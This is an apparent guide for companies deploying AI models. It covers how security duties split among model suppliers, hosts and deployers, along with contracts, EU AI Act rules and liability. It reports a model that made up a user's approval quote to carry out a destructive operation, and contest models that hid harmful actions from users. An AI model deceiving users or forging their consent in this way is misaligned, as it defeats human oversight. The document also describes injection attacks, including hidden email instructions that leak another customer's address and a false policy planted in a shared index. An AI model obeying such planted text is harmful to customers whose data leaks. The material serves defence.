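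Attacks on other products followed a similar pattern. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions. A false note in that memory can affect the agent long after the document it came from is gone. Criminals are also developing their own injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

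### When a supplier rejects a report

When a deployer discovers a weakness, the supplier may not agree that it is one. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public and gave no meaningful help in causing harm. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

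This claim was about a jailbreak, but a claim about prompt injection would lead to a similar disagreement. Anthropic judged the examples by whether they could help someone do serious harm. A deployer would have a lower threshold, since an HR assistant that explains how to pick locks is faulty even if that information is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's standard may be reasonable for its own safeguards, but the deployer still has to block such answers itself.

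EchoLeak was easier to classify as a flaw because an outsider obtained data he had no right to see. When a model merely follows an injected sentence, the supplier can answer that all models sometimes do. A deployer's report is therefore more persuasive if it shows what the attacker gained. It should also include the full request, the time and a record of which model answered, because a fallback model may have produced the output. Even a good report may not persuade the supplier, so the deployer needs protections that do not depend on the supplier's agreement.

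### Keys and unnecessary data

A thief with a stolen API key can run models at the deployer's expense, and the supplier will attribute any misuse to the deployer. At the price given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, 100 million output tokens would cost $4,000. Keys typically leak through source code, configuration files or an app that employees install. The deployer can keep its keys on its own server, give each program a separate one and set a spending limit. A self-hosting company has the same work to do, because its model server, document index and cloud account all need credentials.

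Keys can also leak through prompts. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would reveal any later use. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the AWS credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Depending on its permissions, a real AWS credential could let a thief run models on Bedrock and access stored files. Dragos found evidence of compromised providers, of companies on inference marketplaces (where many hosts sell access to models) reading customers' prompts without permission, and of careless data handling.

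These failures were on the providers' side, and a customer could not have fixed them. But a customer could have kept credentials out of its prompts, and it can revoke any credentials it has already sent.

The same reasoning applies to personal data. The HR assistant's application can replace an employee's name with a placeholder before sending her question and restore it in the answer. It can also leave a blank for her leave balance and fill in the number itself, so the model never receives it. The usual mistake is to send a whole personnel record because one field might be relevant. Placeholders do not hide everything, since "our only pilot in Aberdeen" identifies someone without naming her.

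### Monitoring and human approval

The host monitors mainly for misuse of the model, so the deployer has to monitor for misuse of its own data. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The host would struggle to recognise this warning because it does not know, for example, that a recruiter has no reason to request salary files.

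Some deployers have less of a record than they think. According to AWS, its general activity log, CloudTrail, records calls to Bedrock but not the content of questions and answers. A separate log records the content, but the deployer has to enable it.

Human approval is the last protection before a high-stakes action, and the application must obtain it directly from a person. The Fable 5.1 system card describes a case in which a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model made up a quote from the user giving it. A better check requires a logged-in employee to press a button that the model cannot operate. The approval screen should also show the action, including the recipient and the amount, instead of the model's description of it. In the Gray Swan contest, models took thousands of harmful actions and then gave users answers that concealed them.

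Too many requests for approval make the control useless. If the HR assistant files 200 leave requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day approving them and will probably stop reading them. Only the deployer knows which actions are expensive or hard to reverse, such as changing bank details. It can reserve approval for those and let the assistant file ordinary leave automatically.

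### Staff use of unapproved services

These controls protect only the applications the deployer knows about. When a manager uses a public chatbot, as in the earlier example, the company has no contract with the provider, no log of the data sent and no way to have it deleted. CoSAI calls such use "shadow AI" and observes that it falls between IT security, business units and outside vendors. Unless someone is assigned to look for it, no one is responsible for the risk of a leak.

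The deployer can find some of this use in network records and expense claims. Blocking known AI websites on company computers also helps, but an employee can still use a personal phone, and Udinmwen reports that some AI agents got around corporate protections. A ban alone can backfire by giving employees a reason to hide what they use. It usually works better to provide a good approved service, explain which data may go into it, and ask people who use something else what the approved service lacks. The responsibility matrix should name one person for this work, even though that line lists no supplier or host.

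## Contracts, evidence and law

A responsibility matrix that only the deployer has seen does not bind anyone else. If the HR assistant's matrix makes the host responsible for deleting prompts within 30 days but the host's terms allow 55, the host can keep them until day 55 without breaking any promise. To make the entry enforceable, the deployer has to put it into a contract or rely on a duty that the law already imposes. The deployer also needs evidence that the other party does the work, because it cannot act on a breach it never learns of.

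### Terms to put in the contract

The most direct way to make the matrix binding is to attach it to the contract and state that it takes priority over the supplier's standard terms. Many standard contracts include a clause that makes the signed documents the whole agreement, so a spreadsheet emailed beforehand may not be binding. The entries also have to be precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a party complied. For example, "Host: log security" is too vague, but the entry could instead require the host to delete prompts within 30 days and confirm this in writing every year.

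The incident notice clause needs careful drafting because a supplier may take "incident" to mean only a break-in. The deployer also wants to be told if someone has found a reliable way past the model's safeguards, or if a filter was off for an afternoon. The time limit for giving notice should run from when the supplier first suspects a problem, because an investigation can last for weeks.

The published terms and policies of AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI meet only some of these needs, and an open licence meets almost none.

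| Subject | What the deployer needs | Examples from suppliers' terms and policies | Typical open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility matrix | A version that both parties have signed | AWS describes the division in general terms | Nothing |
| Incident notice | A deadline, and a definition that includes weaknesses in the model | Anthropic's Bedrock terms oblige the customer to report a compromised account, but not Anthropic to report a weakness in Claude | Nothing |
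| Model changes | Notice, and time to test the new version beside the old one | Anthropic's 2025 policy gave at least 60 days before a retirement | The deployer keeps its copy, so it needs no notice |
| Retention | A period, with every exception listed | OpenAI keeps prompts for up to 30 days by default and approves some customers for zero retention | The supplier receives no prompts |
| Audit | Outside assessors' reports and answers to follow-up questions | Anthropic offers eligible organisations its access logs | Freedom to test the weights |
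| Subcontractors | A current list, and notice before it changes | OpenAI discloses that Cloudflare decrypts some connections | Nothing |
| Remedies | Compensation in proportion to the harm, and a right to leave | AWS and Anthropic's Bedrock terms limit most damages to 12 months' payments | None |

The limit on damages can make the other promises nearly worthless. A company that spends $2,000 a month on the HR assistant's model could recover at most $24,000 under a limit of 12 months' fees, however many personnel files leaked. Switching to a model at a quarter of the price would cut the limit to $6,000 without reducing the harm from a leak. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for a separate, higher limit for breaches of confidentiality, and others may need insurance.

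Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms. They can still copy what the terms promise into their matrix and treat everything else as their own work or as a risk they have accepted. They should also save a dated copy of the terms, because suppliers revise the online version.

Customers in the EU have a stronger position when a supplier processes personal data for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the supplier to have a written contract covering deletion, subcontractors and audits, and to report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. Even a small customer should therefore find these terms in an API supplier's data-processing agreement. The terms don't oblige the supplier to report a weakness in the model that has not yet exposed anyone's data.

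### What an open licence leaves out

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. The licence provides the models "as is" and excludes warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. It does not require the licensor to fix flaws or tell anyone about them.

The same licence allows anyone who redistributes the model to sell a warranty or support, but only on their own responsibility. A deployer that wants a warranty for an open-weight model can therefore try to buy one from a host or software vendor. It will have to negotiate, because the large hosts' standard terms disclaim responsibility for such models. Other open-weight licences have extra conditions, so the deployer needs to read the licence for the exact version it downloads.

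### What each document proves

CoSAI lists the minimum evidence to request from each type of vendor. A model provider should supply model cards, documents on its training data, bias evaluations, the results of red-team tests (simulated attacks) and a list of software components. A cloud or platform company should supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of its penetration tests and its promised incident response times. A vendor of a finished AI product should supply everything on both lists that applies.

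| Document | Usual source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Supplier | What the supplier claims about the model and its limits | Whether the claims are true |
| Red-team report | Supplier or outside tester | How one version withstood particular attacks | Other attacks, other versions and different filters |
| Training data documents | Supplier | What the supplier says it collected and screened | Whether screening missed a poisoned document |
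| Signed build record | Supplier | Which process produced a file | Whether that process used sound data |
| Software component list | Supplier or host | Whether a product contains a component with a known flaw | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Penetration test summary | Host | What hired attackers could reach at the time | Changes since the test |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Host, including an API supplier | Whether the listed controls worked over a period | How the model behaves |
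| Security questionnaire | Any vendor | The vendor's own answers, in a standard form | Whether the answers are accurate |

Few suppliers of open-weight models could meet CoSAI's minimum, because most disclose too little about their training data. A deployer that made the full list a condition of purchase might have no open-weight models to choose from, so it has to decide which gaps its own protections can cover.

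The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, whose questions correspond to the controls in its matrix. Vendors can use it to assess themselves, and customers to assess vendors. A vendor can also submit its answers to the Alliance's STAR registry, where Level 1 for AI is a self-assessment. A registry entry saves the customer from writing its own questions and makes vendors easier to compare, but a Level 1 entry rests on the vendor's own claims. The deployer can ask for proof of the few answers that matter most to it, such as who can open customers' logs.

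The deployer also needs evidence of its own controls. For agents that act under human approval or supervision, CoSAI expects quarterly tests of whether a person can override the agent. For agents with more autonomy, it expects emergency shutdown tests every month or after each deployment.

### Where a SOC 2 report stops

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor judges only the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

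A deployer should check that the audit report covers the service it uses, since a company may have had only one of its products audited. The report also lists failed tests and names any subcontractors that the audit left out, such as the cloud company whose machines an API supplier rents. It also lists the controls that the auditor assumed customers would carry out, such as removing the accounts of people who have left. The deployer can copy these controls into its matrix.

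The audit examines the company's procedures. If a supplier lists "we test every model for prompt injection before release" among its controls, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but that does not show that the model passed them or that the tests were any good. An audit could plausibly have caught a mistake like DeepSeek's unprotected database, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor that came from 250 poisoned web pages.

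Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, an opinion piece, argues that buyers have no standard way to assess the model underneath an AI product. It proposes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI produce an equivalent of a SOC 2 Type II report on how they develop and deploy models. Such a report would help with questions that a deployer can't investigate itself, such as who could alter the training data. It would help less with the model's behaviour, because an improved attack program can overturn earlier test results, as happened in Anthropic's coding tests. The deployer would still need recent test results and tests of its own.

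### Splitting incident response

Several parties may need to respond to an incident, so a responsibility matrix with a single entry for "incident response" will have gaps. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for responding to incidents in the Bedrock service and the customer responsible for those on its own side. AWS also offers GuardDuty, which monitors a customer's account for suspicious activity, such as someone logging in from a new location and removing the filters.

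If a thief with a stolen credential does this to the HR assistant, GuardDuty may raise an alert, but the customer has to read it, cancel the credential and restore the filters. If an attacker breaks into Bedrock's serving software instead, AWS has to remove the attacker and repair the software. The customer still has to work out which employees' questions the attacker could have read and notify those employees, because AWS does not know who asked what. If a hidden instruction in a CV causes the leak, Bedrock may have worked as designed, in which case the customer has to deal with the incident alone.

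Responsibility for a flaw in the weights of a model such as Qwen is harder to assign, because AWS runs the model but gives no warranty for it, and Alibaba has no contract with the customer. The deployer should settle in advance who can take the model out of service and which model will replace it. CoSAI recommends testing these arrangements in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and also testing coordination with vendors. An exercise quickly shows, for example, whether staff have the host's emergency number.

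### Who counts as a provider in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude or Qwen, and for the AI systems that companies build with them. It defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. It defines a "deployer" more narrowly than usual, as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

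A company that builds the HR assistant on Claude and puts it into service under its own name is therefore the provider of the system, while Anthropic is the provider of the model. The company is also a deployer under the Act when its staff use the assistant. A company that buys a finished HR assistant is normally only a deployer and has fewer duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates and duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, so guidance written before then may be out of date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the old and new dates side by side.

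| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, and most rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
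| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems was ready, and it covered quality management. ETSI's EN 304 223 may be useful guidance on security, but following it does not give a company this presumption.

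### What suppliers of general-purpose models must provide

Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation about the model's intended tasks, technical design, integration requirements and training data, including the data's type, its origin and how the provider selected it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must also keep more detailed documents for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation for companies is the most useful to the HR assistant's builder, which is legally entitled to request it.

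Providers of models with "systemic risk" have to test them against attacks, report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and misuse. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore exceed the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

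These duties mainly benefit the authorities, because incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office, not to customers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. It also describes a complaint, made in an open letter, that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. A deployer shouldn't assume that a regulator has verified those declarations.

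Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code requires them to describe who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A large customer could ask for that description and use it to find out whom to contact about a weakness.

### The open-source exemption

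Providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. A deployer of an exempt model therefore loses its right to the documents it most needs, though the supplier may publish them voluntarily.

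A model does not qualify for the exemption just because anyone can download it. The supplier must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) lists two arrangements that disqualify a model under the Commission's guidelines: a licence that requires payment for commercial use, and the collection of personal data in return for access, unless this is strictly for security. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so the suppliers of the largest open-weight models may have the full set of duties.

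A supplier can also avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) reports that the original supplier remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. A company that builds a model with this exclusion into a product for the EU market may become the model's provider. A European deployer should therefore check whether a model's licence excludes the EU before downloading the model.

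### High-risk systems and their security

An assistant that ranks job applicants is almost certainly a high-risk system, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, while one that only answers questions about leave probably is not. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must protect it against attacks, including poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make it fail. If the HR assistant's builder uses a downloaded model to add a CV-ranking feature, the builder will have a legal duty to address poisoning in training data it has never seen.

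The Act tries to solve this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model, tools or services to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the model is open. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

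It is hard to see how the rule on written agreements will work for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting the supplier. A licence is a kind of written agreement, but one that promises no help does not meet the rule. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until this is clarified, a company planning a high-risk product takes less legal risk with a supplier that will sign an agreement to help.

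API suppliers may refuse to sign contracts that allow high-risk uses. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, under draft guidance, providers of multi-purpose systems, including APIs for language models, should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their contracts, documentation and marketing if they want to avoid the high-risk duties. A deployer that builds a CV-ranking tool on an API with such terms could breach its contract and have no supplier obliged to help it.

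The AI Act also treats a high-risk system as meeting its cybersecurity requirements if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's main security requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies put on the market, so it would matter to a vendor of HR software but not usually to a company that builds an assistant for its own staff. As adopted in 2024, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and to meet the remaining requirements from 11 December 2027. It also requires them to take care when choosing components from others, including open-source ones.

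Deployers, as the Act defines them, must also follow the provider's instructions for a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers before using it on them. They must keep any of its logs they control for at least six months, so if an API supplier deletes prompts after 30 days, the deployer needs its own copy. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

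The EU's new bans on sexual images take account of who runs a model. A provider may not offer a system that could foreseeably produce such images unless the system has reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training, filters or abuse detection. According to the regulation's preamble, what is reasonable depends on how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release. A company that turns a downloaded image model into a product would be the provider of that product and would have to supply any safeguards that did not come with the weights.

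### When changing a model makes the deployer its provider

*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) summarises three ways a company can become the provider of someone else's high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or turn a system that was not high-risk into one that is. An employer does the third if it buys a leave assistant and starts using it to rank applicants. The original provider must then hand over documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

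A different test applies to a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The company becomes the provider of a new model if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally presumes such an effect if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

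Suppose the original model has 30 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens.

1. Training took about 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. A third of this is 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. The deployer fine-tunes all the weights on 5,000 support conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens.
4. This takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

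The fine-tuning uses 0.00015% of the original computation and would have to be about 220,000 times larger to reach the threshold. To do that, the deployer would need to train the model on about 3.3 trillion tokens, far more text than most companies own. For a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation should use only the active ones.

Deployers often do not know how much computation the supplier used. If they cannot estimate it, the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The deployer in the example would still be about 12,000 times below the lower threshold. A company such as Harvey, which builds its own model on top of a large open one, has more reason to check whether it exceeds the threshold. Even if it does, it only has to document its own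 changes and new training data.

Computation is a poor measure of danger, however. Removing a model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars and uses far less computation than any of these thresholds, but it can increase the risk more than months of harmless training. The Commission describes the guideline as non-binding and says that each case needs its own assessment, so a deployer that removes safeguards shouldn't rely on the number alone. The threshold also applies only to duties for the model, so a company that fine-tunes a model lightly and then sells a recruitment tool built on it is still the provider of a high-risk system.

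### Who pays for the damage

A court may read a responsibility matrix as evidence of what each company had agreed to do. This can count against the deployer if the matrix lists it as responsible for a control that it never built. The matrix does not decide liability, however, and an injured person is not a party to it.

The Air Canada case shows that a customer needs to know little about such arrangements. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the policy elsewhere on the website. When the airline refused the discount, he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small claims body that CoSAI describes as a court. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

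A tribunal ruled in 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and awarded Moffatt, a customer, C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to find out who had made the chatbot. The airline's ability to recover the money from a supplier would depend on their contract. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a deployer would be unwise to expect a better result from denying responsibility for its chatbot's answers.

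EU law will soon give some injured people a stronger claim. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the EU's product liability rules to 1985 and their update to 2024. The updated directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer that builds a defective component into its product can be liable for the harm, and so can the component's maker. Neither can use a contract to escape liability to the victim. Free software supplied outside any business activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

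The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If a manipulated HR assistant sent an employee's wages to a thief, she could not recover the money under the directive and would have to rely on employment law, contract law or a negligence claim.

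The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the idea. For now, these claims depend on national law, so their outcomes may differ between member states.

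In the United States, deployers depend much more on their contracts. CoSAI's framework, from May 2026, still describes federal AI legislation as a possibility. It cites narrower rules and guidance, such as those from the Food and Drug Administration on medical software and from bank supervisors on managing models. These mostly concern the company that uses or sells the product and do not require a model's supplier to provide documents. NIST's planned overlays are a catalogue of controls and do not set legal rules on who pays. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. An American deployer can read what they publish but has to negotiate for anything more. Suppliers that also sell in the EU must prepare documentation for companies there, so an American customer can reasonably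 ask for the same documentation.

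## One support assistant under three hosting arrangements

Suppose a retailer builds an assistant to answer customer emails. It reads 10,000 emails a month, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to €50. It also searches an index of the retailer's policies and past answers. The figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The retailer has chosen an open-weight model and does not fine-tune it. It can use the model through the supplier's API, run the downloaded weights on its own server, or pay a third company to host them. These arrangements differ only in who hosts the model. In all three, the retailer builds the application and runs it, along with the index and the order database, on machines it administers.

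### The responsibility matrix

OWASP's AI security matrix lists 18 types of threat. The table below adds manipulating and leaking retrieved data at the end, because the matrix has no rows for them and OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* treats them as separate threats. The first owner is the party that has to do the main work against a threat in this product, though other parties may have tasks too.

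| Threat | Supplier's API | Self-hosting | Third company's service | Does hosting change the first owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |
| Evasion (misleading the model when it sorts emails) | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |
| Tampering with the running model | Supplier | Retailer | Host | Yes |
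| Tampering with the model during development | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
| Poisoning of training data | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
| Acquiring a poisoned model | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No (judgement) |
| Sensitive data in answers | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No (judgement) |
| Reconstructing training data from answers | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
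| Leak of training data during development | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
| Copying the model through its answers | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No (judgement) |
| Theft of weights from the running system | Supplier | Retailer | Host | On paper only |
| Theft of weights during development | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | No |
| Resource exhaustion | Supplier | Retailer | Host | Partly |
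| Leaking of inputs | Supplier | Retailer | Host | Partly |
| Malicious code in answers | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |
| General attacks on the running system | Supplier | Retailer | Host | Partly |
| General attacks on development and the supply chain | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No (judgement) |
| Manipulation of retrieved data | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |
| Leaking of retrieved data | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | No |

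The retailer is the first owner of 10 of the 20 rows if it uses the API and 15 if it hosts the model itself. If it pays a third company to host the model, that company is the first owner of those five extra rows, and the supplier keeps the five that concern training.

Only tampering with the running model moves completely. Three other rows move in part, because the retailer has work to do under every arrangement:

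- The host limits requests from the retailer's account, while the retailer limits emails from each sender.
- The host protects the emails in its logs. The retailer secures its own mailbox and removes card numbers before sending anything to the model.
- The host patches the serving software, while the retailer patches its mail system, its order database and the application.

Responsibility for preventing theft of weights from the running system moves only formally. OWASP's *2. Input threats* exempts publicly available models from controls against theft and copying, so this row requires almost no work.

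Some of the other entries are debatable. Preventing outsiders from copying the model through its answers is the retailer's job here because they can reach the model only by emailing the retailer. But limits on requests also help against copying, so someone could assign that row to the host, which would add a sixth change. Choosing a trustworthy supplier is always the retailer's job, but whoever loads the weights has to verify the file. Listing that check separately would add a seventh change. Leaving out the theft of public weights would reduce the original five changes to four.

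OWASP's matrix places sensitive data in answers under training data, which would make the supplier responsible for it. But this assistant is much more likely to reveal someone's order than something from the training data, so the retailer has more to do. Attacks on development also concern the retailer, even though it trains nothing, because it may well test the assistant on real customer emails. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* lists test data among the material that a development environment must protect.

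### The index of policies and past answers

The two added rows stay with the retailer because it runs the index itself. In an OWASP example of manipulation that could easily happen here, an attacker sends a customer support system a request containing a made-up returns policy. An agent saves a summary of the request in a shared index, and other agents then repeat the false policy to customers until someone finds and removes the entry.

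The retailer can prevent this by having an employee approve each new entry before the assistant can retrieve it. The retailer should also record where each entry came from and which entries the assistant used for each answer. Without these records, the retailer could delete the false policy but would not know which customers had received it.

Attackers who obtain a leaked index can often turn the numbers that represent each passage back into text. OWASP cites research that recovered about 50–70% of the words in some cases and reconstructed up to 92% of short texts exactly. If someone steals a copy of the index, the retailer should assume that the thief can read the emails in it, even if the original emails are encrypted elsewhere.

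Deleting an email from the mailbox does not delete it from the index. If a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, someone also has to remove the indexed passages, the numbers computed from them and any saved answers that contain them.

### The refund limit

The €50 refund limit restricts losses in the same way under all three hosting arrangements. If 0.5% of the 10,000 emails are hostile, the retailer receives 50 hostile emails a month. If 20% of those succeed, the ten successful attacks cost at most €500. If the assistant could issue refunds of €2,000, the same ten attacks could cost €20,000.

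| Assumption | Successful attacks a month | Maximum loss with a €50 limit | Maximum loss with a €2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hostile emails, 20% succeed | 10 | €500 | €20,000 |
| 50 hostile emails, 40% succeed | 20 | €1,000 | €40,000 |
| 50 hostile emails, all succeed | 50 | €2,500 | €100,000 |
| 500 hostile emails, 20% succeed | 100 | €5,000 | €200,000 |

Hosting can still affect the success rate. For example, the API might include a filter that the retailer doesn't replace when it moves the model to its own server. If the success rate doubled as a result, the maximum loss would rise by €500 with the lower limit and by €20,000 with the higher one. To reduce the loss from €20,000 to €500 without lowering the limit, the retailer would need a model that only 0.5% of hostile emails could manipulate.

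These sums assume that each successful email leads to one refund. If the limit applied only to individual payments, an attacker could collect €2,000 in forty payments of €50. The refund tool therefore has to check the total refunded for each order and customer, and refuse refunds on unpaid orders.

The limit also has to be in the tool's code, not just in the system prompt. OWASP distinguishes a jailbreak, which overcomes the model's own restraints, from an escape, in which an agent does something outside its permitted boundary. A hostile email might cause the model to attempt a €2,000 payment to a customer, but the payment will still fail if the tool rejects the amount.

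Staff have to handle refunds above the limit. Suppose customers request 200 of these a month and each takes three minutes to handle, for a total of ten hours. If half were for €100 or less, raising the limit to €100 would save five hours. At €30 an hour, the retailer would save €150 a month, but its monthly losses from attacks could rise by as much as €500, so on these assumptions it should keep the lower limit.

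The refund tool cannot control what the assistant promises. CoSAI mentions a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The retailer's assistant could similarly promise a €2,000 refund that the tool would never pay, leaving the retailer with a dispute. To avoid this, the application can insert the refund amount into the reply and hold back any reply in which the model's text contains a different amount.

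### An injected email exposes another customer's order

The refund limit also does not protect personal data. Suppose a sender asks about a parcel and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up another order and include the delivery address in the reply. The lookup tool accepts any order number, so the sender receives a stranger's name, address and purchases.

Researchers have shown that similar attacks work on commercial products. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how Zenity Labs hid instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an Agentforce agent processed the enquiry, it collected company names and deal sizes and sent them out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Using DNS bypassed Salesforce's filter for untrusted links. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent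 Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports an earlier demonstration in which Zenity's replica of a customer service agent gave out complete customer records.

An attacker would need less ingenuity against the retailer, because its assistant replies to strangers by design. The stolen data can leave in an ordinary email, which a filter for suspicious links would not stop. The rows for prompt injection and sensitive data in answers all list the retailer as responsible, so it has to handle the incident under every arrangement.

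The retailer is best placed to detect the attack because it can compare the sender with the customer whose order the assistant looked up. The host sees only a normal request from a paying customer. If the retailer has not kept its own records of lookups, it may first learn of the attack from the person whose address leaked.

To contain the attack, the retailer turns off order lookups and passes order questions to staff. In CoSAI's example intervention scheme, a senior operator pauses an agent within about a minute of a policy breach. A retailer with nobody on duty at night could instead have the application turn off lookups automatically after, say, three attempts to open another customer's order.

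The fix is to restrict the lookup tool to orders placed from the sender's email address. Attackers can forge that address, so the application should also send the reply to the address stored with the order, regardless of the email's return address. The retailer also has to decide what the tool does if the customer database is down and it can't check who owns an order. OWASP warns that attackers can deliberately cause such failures if the system then skips the check, so the tool should refuse the lookup.

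The supplier might later train the model to resist this wording, and a host might add it to a filter, but the retailer should not wait for either. Salesforce's customers had to wait because the faulty link filter was part of a finished product. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed the fix at least seven weeks later, on 18 August. The retailer can change its own lookup tool the same day if it notices the attack.

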